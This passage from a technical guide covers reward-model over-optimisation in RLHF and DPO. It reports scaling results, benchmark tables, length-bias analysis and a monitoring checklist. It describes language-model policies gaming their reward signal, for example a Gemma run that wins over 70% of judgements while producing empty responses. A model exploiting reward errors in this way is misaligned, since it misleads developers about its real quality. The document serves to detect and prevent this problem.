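where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = a/2b$ for best-of-N and at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$ for PPO. At 1.5 times the peak distance, PPO has lost about 11% of its best gain and best-of-N has lost 25%. The whole gain is gone at $2.7\,d^*$ for PPO and $2\,d^*$ for best-of-N. Missing the peak slightly therefore costs little, but training far past it can undo all the progress.

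Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the true score started to fall later. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The true score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of the smaller policy.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond the lengths that data covers. Random errors alone do not explain the decline. In the earlier calculation for the best of eight responses, random errors accounted for half of the winner's score, but a higher score still meant higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues use a similar argument to rule out random errors as the sole cause.

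DPO can over-optimise even without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used offline DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$. For all three losses, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model, though IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO. With the loosest constraints, the best results came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter policy declined almost immediately.

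The training statistics were poor indicators of over-optimisation. The DPO loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward had little relation to the win rate. A fall in the probability of the chosen responses was also an unreliable sign, because the win rate at first improved as this probability fell.

More preference data allows more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the average gain in true reward satisfies

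$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that any given response is relevant to a prompt. Raising $M$ from 10,000 to 100,000 lifts the data limit by 11% if $p = 1$ and by 20% if $p = 0.01$. The model assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about responses they do not include, whereas real reward models generalise. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth fitted the square-root-of-log shape well, but used best-of-N selection and reweighting of responses instead of DPO. The result suggests how a KL limit should grow with the data, but does not give a safe value for a particular run.

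### High win rates and lost abilities

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests online DPO directly and checks whether the policies keep abilities that training does not target. The team trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B on three sets of 10,000 examples, covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions from UltraFeedback. The labels came from four sources:

- DeBERTa-v3-large, a reward model chosen as a weak labeller
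- Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety
- Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a strong general reward model
- OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which also labelled pairs for a fourth policy, Qwen2.5-7B

After supervised fine-tuning, the team trained each policy for 625 updates with LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights. They measured how often the labeller preferred the trained policy to the fine-tuned model it started from. They also measured the average change in accuracy on seven benchmarks, including the multiple-choice tests ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense).

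The table shows harmlessness results for random pair selection and active selection, which tries to pick more informative pairs. Figures are averages over three runs, and accuracy changes are in percentage points, with standard deviations.

| Labeller | Policy | Win rate, random | Accuracy change, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Llama | 73.7% | −11.5 ± 16.0 | 96.5% | −0.9 ± 1.0 |
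| DeBERTa | Qwen3 | 97.9% | −5.3 ± 1.5 | 96.7% | −2.1 ± 0.9 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma | 78.9% | −12.4 ± 14.1 | 97.4% | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Beaver | Llama | 86.3% | −1.3 ± 1.6 | 87.5% | −0.4 ± 0.7 |
| Beaver | Qwen3 | 60.2% | 0.0 ± 0.9 | 60.5% | −0.6 ± 0.2 |
| Beaver | Gemma | 54.9% | −9.6 ± 15.9 | 75.9% | +0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork | Llama | 77.1% | +0.2 ± 0.1 | 72.7% | −0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork | Qwen3 | 60.9% | +1.2 ± 0.1 | 61.5% | +0.3 ± 0.8 |
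| Skywork | Gemma | 73.6% | +0.3 ± 0.6 | 72.7% | +0.2 ± 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama | 85.5% | +0.1 ± 0.2 | 78.5% | +1.2 ± 0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 | 85.1% | +0.5 ± 0.3 | 66.4% | +0.7 ± 0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma | 68.5% | +0.3 ± 0.1 | 65.1% | +0.8 ± 0.1 |

With DeBERTa's labels, win rates often passed 90%, but accuracy could fall by more than 10 points. Qwen3 is the clearest example of over-optimisation. Its win rate was 98%, but its accuracy fell by about five points, and this drop varied little between runs.

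The larger average losses probably each come from a single run. An average of −11.5 with a standard deviation of 16 fits two runs that lost about two points and one that lost about 30. Llama's win rates have the same pattern. They average 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points, and because no win rate can exceed 100%, one run must be near 29% and the other two above 90%. If the 29% run is the one that lost 30 points, DeBERTa detected the worst collapse.

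In a Gemma run trained with Beaver's labels, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 updates and to 4 after 300. From update 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the policy's win rate as judged by Beaver was above 70%. Reading a few responses would have exposed this failure, as well as that of a Llama policy trained with DeBERTa's labels, which answered a question about naphthalene with a claim about a presidential election.

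Whether training damaged a policy did not depend only on the strength of the labeller. With random selection on the helpfulness and UltraFeedback prompts, every policy trained with labels from DeBERTa, the weaker labeller, gained accuracy on average. With labels from Skywork, the stronger one, all three policies lost 9 to 10 points on average on UltraFeedback, again with large differences between runs. The average win rates of Llama and Qwen3 also fell below 50% in these runs. When a policy's abilities and its ratings from the labeller both get worse, unstable training is a more likely cause than over-optimisation.

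#### Active selection

The active method first selects the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Each cycle of sampling and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time brought no consistent gain, and with labels from the GPT-5 models, active selection had a lower win rate than random selection in all six comparisons.

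Active selection appeared to prevent collapse in Gemma on the harmlessness prompts, as the table shows. On UltraFeedback, however, Gemma with Skywork's labels lost more than nine points on average with either method, and Llama with DeBERTa's labels lost more than nine points only with active selection. Across all 27 combinations of policy, labeller and prompts, the standard deviations suggest that six collapsed with random selection and three with active selection. A difference that small could easily be chance, so active selection is hard to justify as a safeguard when it takes 20 times as long per cycle.

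### When the reward model learns from the same pairs

Besides their offline comparison, Sun and colleagues at Nvidia tested what happens when a developer has only a set of preference pairs. A 340-billion-parameter reward model again served as the ground truth and labelled responses to 120,000 prompts. The team used these pairs both for offline DPO and to train a new reward model, which scored responses during online training. The table shows how often the ground-truth model scored the trained policy's responses higher than those of its starting point on AlpacaEval prompts.

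| Training | 8B policy | 70B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| Online, scores from the true reward model | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| Online, scores from the learned reward model | 58.5% | 52.2% |

The learned reward model's scores kept rising during training while the true reward model's scores fell. Early stopping could not have improved these results, because the team had already used the true reward model to select the best checkpoint. The learned reward model was not accurate enough to improve the policy much.

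The online runs in the table used the team's own loss, which accounts for the size of score gaps. Online RLOO with the learned reward model did about equally badly, but the team did not test online DPO. In the earlier creative writing experiments, some policies trained by online DPO improved for more than 100 updates with reward models that had also learned from a simulated truth, so poor results are not inevitable. Still, a developer with only fixed pairs should run offline DPO first and keep it as a baseline.

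Sun and colleagues also recommend repeated rounds of offline training, with new responses and labels each time. With DPO, the 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts rose from 68.6% after the first round to 84.5% after the third. They argue that using only a few rounds leaves less opportunity for reward hacking. However, the labels in this test came from the true reward model, so the test does not show how well the method resists a learned model's errors.

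### Length as a worked case

In Meta's chat runs, responses grew longer with both online and semi-online training. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the policy exploiting a length bias in the reward model, Athene-RM-8B. They suggest using a less biased reward model, adding a length penalty to the loss, or selecting checkpoints by a length-normalised score. They used only checkpoint selection, and report that it generalised well to the chat benchmarks.

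Checkpoint selection helps the developer avoid a checkpoint whose high score comes mostly from length, but it does not change the training pairs, which continue to favour longer responses. Ranking checkpoints by score divided by length also depends on the zero point of the Bradley-Terry score, which is arbitrary. Suppose one checkpoint averages a score of 2 with 200-word responses, and another averages 3 with 320-word responses. The first has the higher score per 100 words, at 1.0 against 0.94. Subtracting one point from every score does not change the reward model's preferences, but the second checkpoint then ranks higher, at 0.63 against 0.50.

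A safer method is to measure how much the score rises per extra word among responses to the same prompt, then subtract that amount from a checkpoint's score for each word it has added. This may undervalue answers that are longer because they contain more useful information.

A length penalty acts during training. Subtracting $\alpha$ times the response length $|y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeating the DPO derivation gives the loss

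$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)] + \alpha\,\big(|y_c| - |y_r|\big)\Big).$$

If the chosen response is longer, the loss starts lower and the pair gets less weight. For a chosen response 300 tokens longer than the rejected one, the weight at the first update is 0.43 with $\alpha = 0.001$ and 0.05 with $\alpha = 0.01$, instead of 0.50. The loss still raises the chosen response's probability, even if that response was chosen only because of its length. Subtracting the length penalty from the reward model's scores before pairing can correct the label itself.

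Controlling length does not prevent over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to offline DPO, the policy's win rate still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse. Length is only one of the features a policy can exploit. Responses can also become shorter, as with the empty Gemma responses and the very short ones in Meta's unstable maths runs.

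### Stopping earlier or raising beta

The simplest remedy is to train less. In Gao and colleagues' PPO experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. For a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the learned reward model's score but not the true score, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. KL limits do not transfer between methods, because PPO moved much further from its starting policy than best-of-N selection did for the same improvement.

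Raising $\beta$ limits how far DPO moves the policy, but it does not correct wrong labels. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of what the policy learned when the constraint was tight, and they suggest that a policy with little room to change relies on simple features. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) claims that conservative offline training amplifies reward hacking in later online training of reasoning models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reducing optimisation pressure does not repair an unreliable reward.

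### Retraining the reward model

To keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes, developers can collect labels for some of the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model on this data. The labels must come from people, a verifier or a stronger judge, since labels from the current reward model would repeat its errors.

Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ with a newly trained reward model, and $a$ and $b$ stay constant, the true score becomes

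$$R(d) = d\,\big(a - b \log d + b \log k\big).$$

Taken literally, the formula multiplies both the peak distance and the best achievable score by $k$, so three rounds would triple the gain. They warn that it must fail when $k$ is large.

Simulations support retraining the reward model but suggest a smaller benefit. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation decreased from round to round as the reward models improved, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the policy could improve. These results come from RLHF with a simulated ground truth, so the best retraining schedule for online DPO is still unknown.

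Cost is the main obstacle to repeated human labelling and retraining, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls effective but expensive and slow. A developer can reduce the cost by repeating the earlier 300-prompt test on the current policy and retraining only if the reward model's accuracy has dropped. The test's pairs are probably too few for retraining on their own, so the developer should collect more and combine them all with the original data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model from the policy's internal activations during training, which could reduce the need for new labels.

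### Using several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the average or the lowest score. Aouad and colleagues cite ensembles among the methods that can mitigate over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a study whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

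Shared errors explain why the benefit is limited. If each of $k$ models has an error variance of $\tau^2$, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, their average score has an error variance of

$$\tau^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

In the earlier example with eight responses and $\tau = 1$, the winner's expected quality was 1.00 with one reward model. Four models with independent errors raise it to 1.27. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models raise it only to 1.11, and no number of models would raise it above 1.16. Reward models that share a base model or preference data probably have highly correlated errors, so adding more of them may help little.

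Scoring with four reward models of equal size also takes four times the compute of scoring with one. The developer can use less compute by having a second model check only the chosen and rejected responses, and dropping pairs on which the two models disagree. Either way, a model that influences the pairs is no longer an independent check on the policy, so the developer should keep another one for monitoring. For most runs, a better first reward model and one independent monitor are a more sensible use of compute than a large ensemble.

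### What to monitor

A developer should record every signal in the table below for the starting policy, then again about every 100 updates on the same held-out prompts. In the Gemma run that ended in empty responses, response length had already halved by update 100. No study described here establishes warning thresholds for online DPO, so the developer should use the first few checkpoints to see how much each measure normally varies.

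Capability tests need enough questions to detect a real loss. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is at most about 2.2 points, so a five-point fall is worth investigating. The tests should also cover skills outside the training prompts, since Meta's chat training raised chat scores but lowered maths accuracy.

The KL divergence is also worth recording. The average log-ratio over a random sample of the policy's new responses estimates it. The chosen and rejected responses would give a biased estimate because the program selected them by score.

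| Signal | What it suggests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward model's score rises, but an independent reward model's score falls | The policy is exploiting errors that the two models do not share | Return to the last checkpoint where both scores were rising, and have people or a strong judge label a sample of new pairs |
| Both scores fall | Training is unstable | Restore an earlier checkpoint, then lower the learning rate or tighten gradient clipping |
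| The reward model's accuracy falls on newly labelled pairs | The policy's responses have moved outside the range that the reward model learned from | Retrain the reward model on old and new pairs, or stop |
| Accuracy falls on held-out capability tests | Training is damaging skills that the pairs do not protect | Stop earlier, or add prompts for the lost skill, with a verifier if possible |
| Responses keep getting longer, and the longer response usually wins | The reward model may favour length | Compare its choices with independent labels, and subtract a length penalty before pairing if they confirm the bias |
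| Responses suddenly become very short or empty | The policy is collapsing | Stop at once, read the responses, and restart from an earlier checkpoint with changed settings |
| Entropy falls and duplicates become common | The policy is settling on a few kinds of response | Remove duplicates, raise $\beta$, or choose pairs that favour variety |
| People reading about 50 responses find repeated phrases, self-praise or irrelevant answers | The policy has learned a habit that the automatic measures miss | Count the habit at earlier checkpoints to find when it began, then correct the labels or retrain the reward model |
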